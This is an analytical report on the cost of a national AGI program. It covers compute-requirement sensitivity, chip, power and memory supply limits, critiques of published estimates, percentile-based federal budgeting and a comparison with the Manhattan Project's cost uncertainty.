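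Among the other costs, staff costs are the hardest to dismiss. The largest training runs of 2026 are probably close to 1e27 FLOP, and they have not produced a system that everyone accepts as AGI. If 1e27 FLOP is enough, AGI presumably requires a better method, and a government would have to hire expensive researchers who could find it. A program's salary bill could therefore be highest when its compute bill is lowest.

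The other costs are equally unlikely to stay at $186 billion if the program needs 1e30 FLOP. A $6.2 trillion cluster would need far more power lines, and probably far more political persuasion, than a $300 billion one. In Leicht's budget, the other costs come to about 60 cents for each dollar of compute. If that ratio held at every size, the total would range from about $10 billion to $10 trillion, so it would again vary by a factor of a thousand.

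Political payments and grid connection costs probably grow with the size of a program, though not proportionally, while the cost of a good research team may hardly grow at all. The compute requirement is therefore clearly the most important cost input for a program that expects to need 1e29 FLOP or more. If a program expects to need less than about 1e28 FLOP, the government may learn more about its budget by working out whom it has to hire and whose support it needs.

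### Published sensitivity analyses

Researchers have tested how much the assumptions in compute-based models matter, but the models forecast dates and economic growth rather than a program's budget. Davidson varied his model's parameters one at a time, from a "conservative" value to an "aggressive" one, and ranked them by their effect on takeoff speed. He defines takeoff speed as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them.

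The training requirement came first. The extra compute needed to get from 20 percent to 100 percent, which he calls the effective FLOP gap, came second. The next two were how much less efficient research becomes when more people work on it in parallel, and how much software improves for a given research effort.

This ranking is only weak evidence for the claim. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which accompanies the model, describes the exercise as "a superficial sensitivity analysis". Varying one parameter at a time doesn't show what happens when several change together, and Davidson doesn't think his parameters are independent. For example, the gap can't be larger than the distance between today's systems and AGI, so a low compute requirement rules out a large gap. In a separate analysis, he ran 10,000 simulations with correlated parameters, but he now suspects he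 made the correlations too strong.

Davidson's results for dates show why the compute requirement can look less important in a forecast than it is for a budget. He compared three requirements and used a wider gap for each larger one.

| Requirement with 2020 algorithms | Year AI could automate nearly all cognitive work |
|---|---|
| 1e33 FLOP | 2038 |
| 1e36 FLOP | 2044 |
| 1e39 FLOP | 2050 |

In the model, a thousandfold increase in the compute requirement delays full automation by only six years. The delay is short because spending grows and chips and software improve at compounding rates, and AI speeds up the improvement as it takes over more of the research. A government that has already set its training date can't wait the extra six years, so at a constant price per FLOP it has to pay a thousand times as much for compute.

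The requirement has a fairly mild effect on takeoff speed as well, despite coming first in the ranking. In a post about the report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson puts the chance of a takeoff lasting less than a year at about 25 percent. If his median requirement were 1e31 FLOP instead of 1e36, he would raise that to about 40 percent. The same change would cut the cost of a training run by a factor of 100,000, which would have a larger effect on a national program's budget.

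Other parameters can matter much more for a budget than for takeoff speed. One is how far a developer can make up for a smaller training run by letting the finished system think for longer, which Davidson ranks seventh. In his example, a system trained with a tenth of the compute that AGI requires makes up the difference by thinking for 100 times as long. He guesses that this tradeoff could reduce the training run needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, and possibly more. Including it brings his best-guess date forward by about five years. A reduction of three orders of magnitude would equal the entire width of the illustrative distribution, although the government would have to spend some of the savings on chips to run the system.

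Growth rates matter more for dates than for a budget. Crox's update of Davidson's model, *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, gave an earlier date partly because it raised the growth of algorithm-adjusted compute from about 2.5x to about 12x a year. Much of that growth comes from companies spending more on training, which doesn't make a FLOP cheaper for a government. But part of it comes from better algorithms, which reduce the number of FLOP a government has to buy.

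Davidson's model sets spending using assumptions about how quickly investment grows, then calculates the date of AGI. A government planning a budget instead chooses the date first and needs to work out how much money it will take.

*GATE*, Epoch AI's model of the economy, lets users change the compute requirement for full automation and other inputs, such as the returns to research and the limits of hardware efficiency. Its published robustness tests check whether the model's broad conclusions hold under different assumptions. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* added investor uncertainty, obstacles to workers changing jobs, and research benefits that investors don't capture. The model still predicted explosive growth around the point of full automation, and 12 percent annual growth in world output once AI had automated 40 percent of tasks.

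According to Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE*, the economy can build up enough algorithm-adjusted compute to automate most tasks even when the returns to research are modest. This is partly because, in the model, investment in compute may exceed 10 percent of world GDP, about 50 times the level at the time of the announcement. A whole economy would invest that much if it expected vast returns, but a single government could not raise nearly as much. In the model's documentation, Epoch AI warns that the numerical predictions are "substantially more uncertain and unreliable" than the broad patterns and can go wrong for some combinations of inputs.

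The most critical assessment comes from RAND, a research organization that advises governments. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that in compute-based models "parameter sensitivity is extreme". They note that modest changes to the estimates of biological efficiency can move the dates in Cotra's model by decades, and that nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested either her model or Davidson's. The report reviews other people's work, and RAND discloses that language models wrote most of the first draft under the direction of its researchers, who checked and revised it.

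Sarma and colleagues also say that the results of Davidson's model depend mostly on how quickly and completely AI can automate research. This seems to conflict with Davidson's own ranking, which puts the training requirement first, though several of the parameters just below it concern automation. Those parameters would matter little to a program that bought all its chips in advance and trained one model, but they would matter a great deal to a program that used its early models to find better algorithms for later ones, because faster automation would reduce the compute it still had to buy.

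## When does more money stop buying more compute?

The earlier cost table lists a 1e30 FLOP run at $6.2 trillion, assuming the chips are available. At 8-bit precision and 40 percent utilization, finishing that run in 100 days takes about 145 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold only about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, so a government with $6.2 trillion would still have to wait for more chips to be made.

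The table below compares runs of different sizes with Epoch AI's figures for single data centers and with its estimate that five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

| Final run (FLOP) | H100-equivalents for 100 days | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1e27 | 145,000 | somewhat more than xAI's Colossus 1 at its launch in 2024 |
| 1e28 | 1.4 million | planned size of Colossus 2 |
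| 1e29 | 14 million | everything Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned at the end of 2025 |
| 1e30 | 145 million | seven times all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 |

If AGI requires up to about 1e28 FLOP, a government can get the compute by spending enough money. At 1e30 FLOP, the main constraint is how long the world will take to make enough chips and connect enough power to run them.

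### Limits on a run in 2030

In a 2024 study of scaling, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of several constraints would allow by 2030. Its figure of 2e29 FLOP comes from those estimates.

| Constraint | Supply in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power across many US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips for one developer's training | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 |
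| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Communication delays | present network designs | 3e30 to 1e32 |

Epoch AI expected power to run short first. Its estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s drawing 27 megawatts. A 2e29 FLOP run would use 5,000 times as much compute. But by 2030, chips should be four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic should double their efficiency again, and runs should last three times as long, so the run would need only about 200 times as much power, or 6 gigawatts.

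Money can buy a lot of generating capacity. Developers can build gas and solar plants in under two years, and Epoch AI estimated that paying for all the generation would add about 40 percent to the cost of the chips in 2030. Expanding the grid takes longer. A transmission line takes about ten years, new power plants have recently waited an average of five years for a connection, and a transformer can take two years to arrive.

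Chip production also limits how much compute money can buy. Manufacturers package each AI processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI expected packaging and memory to limit production more than the supply of processors. Its median forecast was that one developer could train on the equivalent of 100 million Nvidia H100 chips, enough for 9e29 FLOP. Even if TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors, devoted all its advanced production to AI chips until 2030, the limit would rise only to between 1e30 and 2e31 FLOP.

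The data estimate is the least certain. The text on the indexed web would be enough for a training run of about 8e28 FLOP, and adding images and video would allow a larger one. Developers can also have AI models write training material, but Epoch AI guessed that this would roughly double the compute needed. A shortage of data would therefore increase spending on chips.

Communication delays also limit the size of a training run, however many chips a developer buys. Training proceeds in steps. In each step, the chips process a batch of data and exchange results before the next step starts. A developer with more chips can use larger batches, but past a certain size the model learns little more from a larger batch. A bigger run therefore needs more steps, and each step takes a minimum time because signals have to travel between chips at every layer of the model. Epoch AI estimated that a run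 of up to nine months would hit this "latency wall" between 3e30 and 1e32 FLOP.

The bottom of that range is only three times the high assumption for AGI. Davidson's median is above the top of the range, even after adjusting for algorithms that improve 3x a year until 2030. No budget would make a run that large possible on present networks, although engineers might raise the limit with faster connections or a different network layout.

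### How the forecast looks in late 2026

Chip production has grown about as fast as Epoch AI thought possible. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI expected the number of AI chips produced to rise by 30 to 100 percent a year and new chips to get 44 percent faster each year. At those rates, the total computing power of the chips produced each year would be 1.9 to 2.9 times that of the year before. Epoch AI estimates that the industry installed 2.7 times as much new compute in 2025 as in 2024.

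The median forecast for 2030 also requires less growth than that. If one developer could put about a quarter of the world's chips into a single run, as the study assumed, a run on 100 million H100-equivalents would require a world stock of about 385 million. To reach that from 20 million at the end of 2025, the stock would have to grow about 1.8-fold a year until the end of 2030, compared with threefold growth in 2025.

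Single sites are also ahead of schedule. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the Anthropic-Amazon campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 megawatts of operating IT power in November, ahead of Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts. New Carlisle's figure is already at the bottom of the range for 2030. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) describes proposals for campuses of several gigawatts whose developers plan to generate their own power off the grid. Some of these campuses will never be built.

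The outlook for memory is worse. SK Hynix, which supplies Nvidia, warned in October that the shortage could last through 2030, and it has long-term agreements covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Han (2026) reported in August that manufacturers had already finished much of their bargaining over 2027 supply (*2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply*).

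High-bandwidth memory and ordinary memory are both types of DRAM and compete for the same silicon wafers. Three companies make about 90 percent of the world's DRAM. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* cites a JP Morgan forecast that DRAM prices will have risen 400 percent between 2024 and the end of 2026. Manufacturers are expanding, but they also have to worry about overcapacity later, a risk Howell (2026) raises in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*.

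Microsoft has already run into a limit that a national program would also face, which is that suppliers can't always deliver capacity as fast as a buyer is willing to pay for it. In October, Microsoft cut its planned capital spending for 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*.

2e29 FLOP by 2030 still looks like a sound forecast, though perhaps slightly cautious. The bigger doubt is whether companies will keep paying. Worldwide spending on AI data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year. The combined free cash flow of Amazon, Google and Meta fell from $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $45.2 billion a year later, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading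 developers use most of the world's chips, spending would have to more than double each year to keep their compute growing fourfold annually. It considers that possible only if AI has begun to speed up the whole economy.

### Could a national program do it by the end of 2027?

Berg and Ho argued in July 2025 that a national program could reach 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2027, three years ahead of the earlier forecast. They made one estimate from an Apollo-sized budget and another from the supply of chips. For the second, they extrapolated Nvidia's sales to American customers to get 27 million H100-equivalents in the United States. They estimated that these chips could perform 3e29 FLOP in 100 days and would need 7.4 gigawatts of power.

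Neither number quite follows from the stated inputs. At 8-bit precision and 40 percent utilization, 27 million H100s perform about 1.9e29 FLOP in 100 days. Reaching 3e29 would require about 160 days or 64 percent utilization. If this is a mistake, it matters little, because 1.9e29 is very close to the headline estimate of 2e29.

The power figure matters more. Berg and Ho start from 10,200 watts for a server with eight H100s and add 10 percent for cooling and other overhead. That is about 1,400 watts per chip, or 38 gigawatts for 27 million chips. They assume that chips become 40 percent more efficient every year, which would halve the total in about two years. They also list 40 percent utilization among the inputs and seem to have multiplied the power by it. Without that step, their 7.4 gigawatts would be 18.5.

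Utilization shouldn't reduce the power by nearly that much. A chip running at 40 percent of its rated speed is still moving data and waiting on other chips, and the site needs enough wiring and transformers for its peak load. Epoch AI's 2024 study used peak power with no such discount. The higher figure also agrees with the forum estimate for Rubin Ultra mentioned earlier. At 600 kilowatts each, its 30,000 racks would draw 18 gigawatts.

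OpenAI's fleet offers a practical check on the 7.4-gigawatt figure. At the end of 2025 it had 1.9 gigawatts for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or some 1,100 watts each. At that rate, 27 million H100-equivalents would need 30 gigawatts. A cluster made up entirely of newer Rubin chips, at the density Bernstein assumed and training entirely at 8 bits, would need about 12 gigawatts. Nvidia's denser reference design would bring this down to nearly 8. Something close to 7.4 gigawatts may therefore be possible, but only with a cluster made up entirely of the newest chips, which are in shortest supply.

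The difference between 7.4 and 18.5 gigawatts undermines part of Berg and Ho's case. They noted that American utilities planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, which would cover the lower figure but less than half of the higher one. An 18.5-gigawatt site would have about 16 times the IT power of New Carlisle. The program could easily afford the gas plants. Berg and Ho priced 7.4 gigawatts of them at about $8 billion, so 18.5 gigawatts would cost about $20 billion, less than 3 percent of their program's budget.

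A program could spread a training run across the country instead of building one enormous site. Epoch AI calculates that synchronizing data centers on an 11,000-kilometer loop of fiber takes at least 110 milliseconds, so a 300-day run has time for about 240 million updates. With batches as large as GPT-4 is rumored to have used, that allows a run of 6e31 FLOP.

Bandwidth between sites is a tighter limit. With a single high-end network switch at each site, a training run could reach only about 3e28 FLOP, but developers can add switches and fiber fairly cheaply, and Epoch AI expects the bandwidth available by 2030 to support at least 3e29 FLOP. Training across many sites therefore looks feasible at the scale Berg and Ho consider, although nobody has publicly demonstrated it at close to 18 gigawatts.

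If a program insisted on using a single site, the recent trend gives a later date. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, reaching 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025. At that pace, it would reach 27 million in spring 2029.

### Bidding for chips or taking them

When Berg and Ho wrote, an Apollo-sized program's budget of $244 billion a year looked like enough to transform the industry. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft now expect to spend about three times that, $720 billion to $740 billion, on capital projects in 2026. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* cites a Bank of America estimate that spending by the largest data center companies could reach $1.16 trillion in 2027. An Apollo-sized program would be one of several large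 customers in this market.

A simple model illustrates what happens when a customer that size arrives. Suppose that factories can't increase output within the year, that other buyers go on spending $1 trillion regardless of price, and that every buyer gets chips in proportion to what it spends. Then

program's share of the year's supply = program's spending ÷ (program's spending + $1 trillion).

The last column of the table converts the program's share into training compute at $6.2 per 1e18 FLOP, the price before the program started bidding.

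| Program's spending in one year | Share of supply | Value at the old price | Final run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $244 billion | 20% | $196 billion | 3.2e28 |
| $1 trillion | 50% | $500 billion | 8e28 |
| $2 trillion | 67% | $667 billion | 1.1e29 |
| $6.2 trillion | 86% | $861 billion | 1.4e29 |

Under these assumptions, a government that tried to buy the whole 1e30 FLOP cluster in a single year would get about a seventh of it, and no amount of money would buy more than 1.6e29 FLOP. The Apollo-sized program would lose only a fifth of its purchasing power, but it would also raise the prices everyone else pays by 24 percent.

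Real markets are less rigid, because companies would buy fewer chips as prices rose, leaving more for the government, and factories would expand within a few years. But a newcomer in 2027 couldn't buy chips or memory that other buyers had reserved under long-term contracts in 2026. Private demand alone had already raised the price of GPU time by about 30 percent by May, according to Epoch AI. The DX rating that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission wanted would give the program priority over other customers of American suppliers, but it would not directly bind memory factories in South Korea or TSMC's factories in Taiwan.

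A government could instead requisition chips that companies already own, or pay the companies to lend them. The five largest owners had about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If their holdings grow two- to threefold in 2026, which is roughly what Epoch AI expects for the world, they will have 28 million to 43 million by the end of the year. The companies would then have Berg and Ho's 27 million chips a year early, without a national program, and most of the chips would already have power.

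Borrowing existing chips would also cost far less than buying new ones. A 1.9e29 FLOP run costs about $1.2 trillion at the $6.2 purchase rate but about $200 billion at August's rental price for an H100. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt data center full of Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month. At that rate, the owners of 18.5 gigawatts would lose about $120 billion of revenue in 100 days. A program of Apollo's size could afford either amount, and it wouldn't need any new factories.

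Companies already use these chips to serve customers, rank advertisements and run their own research, all of which would stop if the government took the chips. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, much of it in chips of its own design, and Amazon has a different design, so running a single training job across the whole pool would require its own engineering project. Companies that expected the government to take their chips might also order fewer of them.

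Berg and Ho estimate that pooling the nation's chips would by itself give the largest project four or five times as much compute and move the trend forward by about a year. A government can do this only once, because further growth then depends on the chip factories again. But for requirements between about 1e28 and 2e29 FLOP, the power to pool chips may be worth more to a program than several hundred billion extra dollars.

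### Time that money can't buy

A program that built its own data centers would wait about 24 months from approval until its first chips were running, based on the United States average reported by Phillips-Robins and colleagues. They find that a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt site about $543 million over its lifetime, more than the $441 million it would lose if electricity prices doubled. A government in a hurry should therefore be willing to pay well above the usual price for power that is available now, but spending more can't make the permits, transformers and chips all available immediately.

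The need for trial runs also limits how quickly a program can scale up. Berg and Ho's scenario increases training compute by almost three orders of magnitude within about two years, and they list this increase among their reasons for doubting the scenario. Developers find out what goes wrong at one scale before they attempt the next. Even with a much smaller jump, GPT-4.5 took longer and needed far more human effort than OpenAI had expected.

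Suppose the largest run so far used 1e27 FLOP, a program wants 1e30, and its engineers insist on trials at 1e28 and 1e29. If each of the three runs lasts 100 days and the engineers need 90 days after each trial to study the results, the sequence takes 480 days. The trials add only 11 percent to the computation, so they add little to the cost. But the runs have to happen in order, so a second cluster wouldn't shorten the sequence. A program whose chips arrive over three years could fit the trials in while it waited, but one that requisitioned all its chips at once would have a cluster sized for a run its engineers weren't ready to start.

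A government short of chips could instead run a smaller cluster for longer, but beyond a certain length, a run would finish sooner if it started later. If algorithms get three times as efficient every year and a run can't adopt improvements after it starts, no run should last longer than 1 ÷ ln(3) years, or about 332 days. For example, if the program delays a 500-day run by 136 days, the compute requirement falls by a third and the run takes 332 days. It finishes on day 468, a month earlier than if it had started at once. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the limit is 204 days. On a cluster of 27 million H100-equivalents, 332 days of training comes to about 6e29 FLOP, still short of 1e30.

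The same improvement in algorithms makes a shortage of chips less serious than the cost table suggests. Suppose that the largest feasible run at the end of 2030 is 2e29 FLOP and that AGI takes 1e30 with that year's algorithms, so the program is short by a factor of five. If the feasible run grows fourfold a year and the requirement falls threefold, the gap shrinks 12-fold a year and closes in about eight months. If the feasible run only doubles each year, the gap closes in about eleven months. Closing it immediately would cost an extra $5 trillion at a constant price, and nobody could deliver the chips by then.

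## How much would a government have to appropriate if it funded the program all at once?

A legislature that funded the whole program at the start would first have to decide how confident it wanted to be that the money would be enough. US agencies face the same question with satellites and aircraft. Their standard method is to plot the probability that a budget will be enough against the size of the budget, then pick a point on that curve. For AGI, moving a short way along the curve changes the budget by hundreds of billions of dollars.

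### How agencies turn a probability into a budget

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal spending for Congress. Its manual for estimators, the *Cost Estimating and Assessment Guide* (2020), updates a 2009 edition. GAO has applied the criteria in the 2009 edition to spacecraft, aircraft carriers and the census.

Estimators begin with a low, a most likely and a high cost for each part of a program. A computer picks a random cost for each part within that range, adds these costs into a program total, and repeats this thousands of times. Plotting the totals in ascending order produces an S-shaped curve, which gives the chance, called the budget percentile, that the program will cost no more than a given sum.

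GAO's *Cost Risk Analysis Data and Methods* estimates the cost of an order for 32 drones. The most likely costs of all the parts add up to $2.47 billion, but there is only about a 15 percent chance that the program will cost that little, because the parts' costs can rise further above their most likely figures than they can fall below them. The software, for example, might cost $3 million less per drone than its most likely figure, or $17 million more. A budget of $2.61 billion would have a 50 percent chance of covering the program's cost, and $2.79 billion would have an 80 percent chance.

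The manual leaves the choice of percentile to the agency. According to GAO's *Cost Contingency*, no confidence level counts as best practice, though agencies often budget to the mean of the curve, which tends to fall between the 55th and 65th percentiles. GAO suggests that 70 or 80 percent has advantages for a high-risk program, partly because it leaves some money for unforeseen problems. According to slides from ICEAA (2023), an association of cost estimators, the Defense Department requests the mean but typically awards the contract at about the 20th percentile.

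NASA tells its directorates to budget projects above $250 million at "a 70 percent JCL or as approved by the Decision Authority". The JCL, or joint cost and schedule confidence level, is the chance that a project will finish both within its budget and on time. The official who approves the project can accept less than 70 percent but has to justify it in writing, and funding below 50 percent also needs a written justification. The rule is in NPR 7120.5F, which GAO's *NASA* (2026) still describes as the agency's primary project management policy.

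### The AGI curve

The table applies the method to the illustrative distribution (1e27 to 1e30 FLOP) at the illustrative price of $6.2 per 1e18 FLOP.

| Budget percentile | Budget | Final run it pays for (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 50th (median) | $196 billion | 3.2e28 |
| 70th | $590 billion | 9.5e28 |
| 80th | $1.15 trillion | 1.9e29 |
| 85th (mean) | $1.8 trillion | 2.9e29 |

Going from the 50th to the 80th percentile adds 7 percent to the drone budget but multiplies the AGI budget by almost six. An agency can treat the choice of percentile as a detail for the drones, because all the sensible options are within $180 million of each other. For AGI, moving from the 70th to the 80th percentile adds about $560 billion.

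These sums cover only the computing, so Leicht's figures for staff and political costs would add $186 billion to each. They also leave out uncertainty about the price of a FLOP. If the other six inputs to the cost of computing are uncertain by the factors used earlier, and the median stays the same, the 70th percentile rises to about $670 billion and the 80th to about $1.4 trillion.

NASA's joint standard would be harder to meet because it also requires the chips to arrive on time. Suppose there is a 15 percent chance that the data centers open too late, whatever the compute requirement is. To have a 70 percent chance of meeting both cost and schedule, the government would then need to fund the 82nd percentile of cost, about $1.4 trillion rather than $590 billion.

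Small overruns would also be rare. An AGI program with a budget at the 70th percentile would have a 30 percent chance of running over, made up of a 26 percent chance of running over by more than 30 percent and a 4 percent chance of running over by less. Congress has to reauthorize a NASA project that exceeds its baseline development cost by more than 30 percent, and under a similar rule most overruns of the AGI program would require reauthorization.

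A $590 billion budget is about as likely to be far too large as it is to fall short. A government that spent all of it on a cluster would have about a 28 percent chance of buying at least ten times as much compute as it needed. A budget that meets NASA's 70 percent figure for cost alone therefore has a better than even chance of either falling short or being at least ten times too large.

### Why the average cost is nine times the median

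The illustrative distribution is symmetrical in orders of magnitude but very lopsided in dollars. If AGI takes a tenth of the median compute, the government saves $176 billion. If it takes ten times the median, which is equally likely, the government pays an extra $1.8 trillion. Expensive surprises therefore pull the average up much further than cheap ones pull it down. For a log-normal distribution, the size of the effect depends only on the width:

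mean ÷ median = e^(s² ÷ 2),

where s is the standard deviation measured in natural logarithms. The 0.91 orders of magnitude in the illustrative distribution are equal to 2.1 in natural logarithms, so the ratio is e^2.2, or about 9, and the mean is about $1.8 trillion.

The most expensive 5 percent of possible outcomes account for about two-thirds of that average, and the most expensive 1 percent account for about 40 percent. The cheaper half account for less than 2 percent. In the top 1 percent, the training run costs more than $26 trillion, which is most of a year's US GDP. No government would pay that, so it makes little sense to let those outcomes determine the budget. If the program gave up after spending $6.2 trillion, its average cost would drop to about $890 billion, including the full $6.2 trillion in the cases where it failed.

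With a wider distribution, the mean is useless as a budget figure. Barnett's forecast, adjusted to 2030 by assuming that algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, gives a median training run cost of about $285 billion. But the forecast's standard deviation is three orders of magnitude, so the mean cost is roughly 200 million times US GDP.

Budgeting to the mean works better for an agency with many programs, because savings on some can pay for overruns on others. GAO cites research showing that if an agency funds every program at its 80th percentile, the whole portfolio can end up funded above its 95th percentile, with more money than it needs. A country would presumably have only one AGI program, so it couldn't use savings on other AGI programs to cover an overrun. Even in a portfolio, one program can cause most of the overruns. GAO reports that the Orion crew capsule accounts for almost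 75 percent of the cumulative cost overruns across NASA's major projects in development.

### The chance of success that each budget buys

Policymakers may find it easier to start with a budget and look up its chance of success. In this table, success means only that the government can afford the final training run. The last column shows the extra cost of each percentage point gained over the row above.

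| Budget | Final run (FLOP) | Chance that it is enough | Cost per extra percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6.2 billion | 1e27 | 5% | $1.2 billion |
| $62 billion | 1e28 | 29% | $2.3 billion |
| $620 billion | 1e29 | 71% | $13 billion |
| $6.2 trillion | 1e30 | 95% | $230 billion |

On the same curve, the European laboratory that Juijn and colleagues proposed would have about a 24 percent chance of training AGI, Leicht's project 59 percent, and Berg and Ho's Apollo-sized program 74 percent, though none of these plans was designed to reach a particular probability.

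The percentages assume that compute is the only obstacle, which is optimistic. A program with enough chips could still fail for lack of good researchers, suitable training data or an idea nobody has had yet. If there is a 20 percent chance that no amount of compute would be enough with the methods available, the $590 billion budget gives a 56 percent chance of success instead of 70. Getting back to 70 percent would take $2.2 trillion, and no budget could raise the chance above 80 percent.

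The last row of the table also ignores supply limits. The largest run that Epoch AI thinks feasible by 2030 would cost about $1.24 trillion and have an 81 percent chance of being enough for AGI, so a larger appropriation would not raise the chance of meeting a 2030 deadline.

### Groves and the factor of ten

The Manhattan Project also had to pay for factories before anyone knew how much they had to produce. On October 5, 1942, General Leslie Groves, who had just taken charge, met Arthur Compton and about fifteen of his senior scientists in Chicago. Groves wanted to know how much plutonium or uranium-235 a bomb would need, because that would determine the size of the plants.

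In *Groves on Making the Bomb*, an excerpt from his memoir *Now It Can Be Told*, Groves recalls asking scientists how accurate their estimate of the fissionable material needed for each bomb was. He expected to hear 25 or 50 percent, and "was horrified" when they said it was correct to within a factor of ten. If they estimated a hundred pounds, the right amount could be anywhere from ten to a thousand. He compared himself to a caterer preparing for between ten and a thousand guests.

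Groves told the story again in 1965, in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *General Leslie Groves's Interview*. He added that he had spotted a wrong exponent on the scientists' blackboard, and that correcting it changed their answer by another factor of ten.

Early estimates of the project's cost were low. In November 1941, Compton's committee thought that a bomb would take between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235, according to the Department of Energy. The committee estimated that separating enough uranium-235 would cost $50 million to $100 million, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. A month later, Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, expected to spend $4 million or $5 million on research, engineering plans and pilot plants before the Army took over full-scale construction, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military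 Purposes*.

By December 1942, the estimate for the entire atomic bomb program was about $400 million. Bush (1942), in *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs*, warned that nobody could yet estimate the exact amount "even approximately". He said the estimate had risen since June partly because scientists had raised the expected size of a bomb from 5–10 kilograms to 15–25, which meant larger plants. The other reason was that he had hoped to narrow four production methods to one or two but had only narrowed them to three.

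Roosevelt approved the program that month, and it eventually cost more than $2 billion, according to the Department of Energy's *Final Approval to Build the Bomb*. That is about five times Bush's estimate. (The department's history says that he itemized $500 million, but the total in his report is $400 million.)

Percentile budgeting would have brought Bush's request closer to the final cost, but still left it well short. If he had taken $400 million as his median and treated a factor of ten in either direction as a 90 percent interval for the cost, the 70th percentile would have been about $830 million and the 80th about $1.3 billion.

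The US government could absorb the Manhattan Project's overrun because the project was small next to the war. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending through August 1945 at $20 billion in 1996 dollars, or 0.6 percent of the war's total cost of about $3.3 trillion. Vannevar Bush also wanted the president to control the money, so that nobody would have to reveal the project by defending the request before an appropriations committee. A fivefold overrun on a $590 billion program would bring the total to nearly $3 trillion, which would be hard to keep secret.

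### How the project hedged

Bush's report budgeted $150 million for a gaseous diffusion plant to separate uranium, $100 million for a plant to make plutonium in nuclear reactors, and $10 million for a small electromagnetic plant, also to separate uranium. Another $20 million would go to heavy water, which might work better than graphite in the reactors. The engineers who reviewed the project thought diffusion had the best overall chance of success, but the reactors might deliver sooner. The centrifuge was the only method Bush cut back to limited research.

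Keeping several methods was sensible, because early favorites could turn out badly. In one morning in Chicago, Groves and the scientists narrowed the proposals for cooling the pile from five to two. Helium was the clear favorite, but the project later switched to water.

But the extra plants mainly protected the project against the failure of a method, and less against the factor of ten. If a bomb had needed ten times as much material as expected, every plant would have been too small. A national AGI program could hedge similarly by paying for two or three different approaches to training, which would improve its odds if compute is not the only obstacle. But if each approach needs its own full-sized run, the program would have to pay for compute two or three times over, and the cost of each run would still be uncertain.

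### Is the comparison fair?

The compute needed for AGI depends on the year and on the definition of AGI. Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, had a fixed quantity to plan around, because physics determines the critical mass of a given bomb design. Early calculations at Los Alamos put it at 15 kilograms for uranium-235 and 5 for plutonium, which turned out to be roughly right, partly by luck.

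Scientists could also learn about critical mass from small samples. According to Bush, 100 grams of material would be enough for useful physical measurements, and the $10 million electromagnetic plant was the quickest way to get it. The project could therefore buy some of the missing information for about 2.5 percent of its estimated cost. Small training runs show how quickly a model's errors shrink as compute increases, but not how small the errors have to be before the model counts as AGI.

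A Manhattan Project plant that was too small would still have produced bombs, but more slowly. Groves said that if he wanted three bombs a month, the plants might deliver as little as 0.3 a month, or about one every three months. A cluster that is too small can also train for longer, but only up to a limit of about 332 days if algorithms improve threefold a year. A 100-day run could therefore be extended by a factor of about 3.3, which is not enough to make up for a tenfold shortfall.

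All of these differences make AGI harder to budget for than the bomb was. The range is also wider, because the illustrative distribution for AGI spans a factor of 1,000, while the bomb estimate, uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction, spanned a factor of 100.

In one respect, though, the bomb was no easier to budget for, because the government had to commit to the plants years before it could measure how much material each bomb would take. Groves writes that uncertainty about the amount persisted until shortly before the test of July 1945. In his wartime *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, he was still reporting that the implosion bomb would need more material than he had hoped.

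### Are these percentiles more precise than anyone's knowledge?

The distribution behind these figures is a judgment about something that has never happened. Estimators can compare a new drone with old ones, but they have no earlier AGI to compare. The 70th percentile of $590 billion is therefore less solid than GAO's figure for the drones, though the arithmetic makes them look alike.

Experts can disagree widely. Bayesian Investor's *The Manhattan Project* (2022) recounts that Groves asked experts whether the leading plan for making plutonium would work. One put the chance at 99 percent and another at 1 percent. A budget based on either answer would have depended more on which expert Groves asked than on the plan's actual chances.

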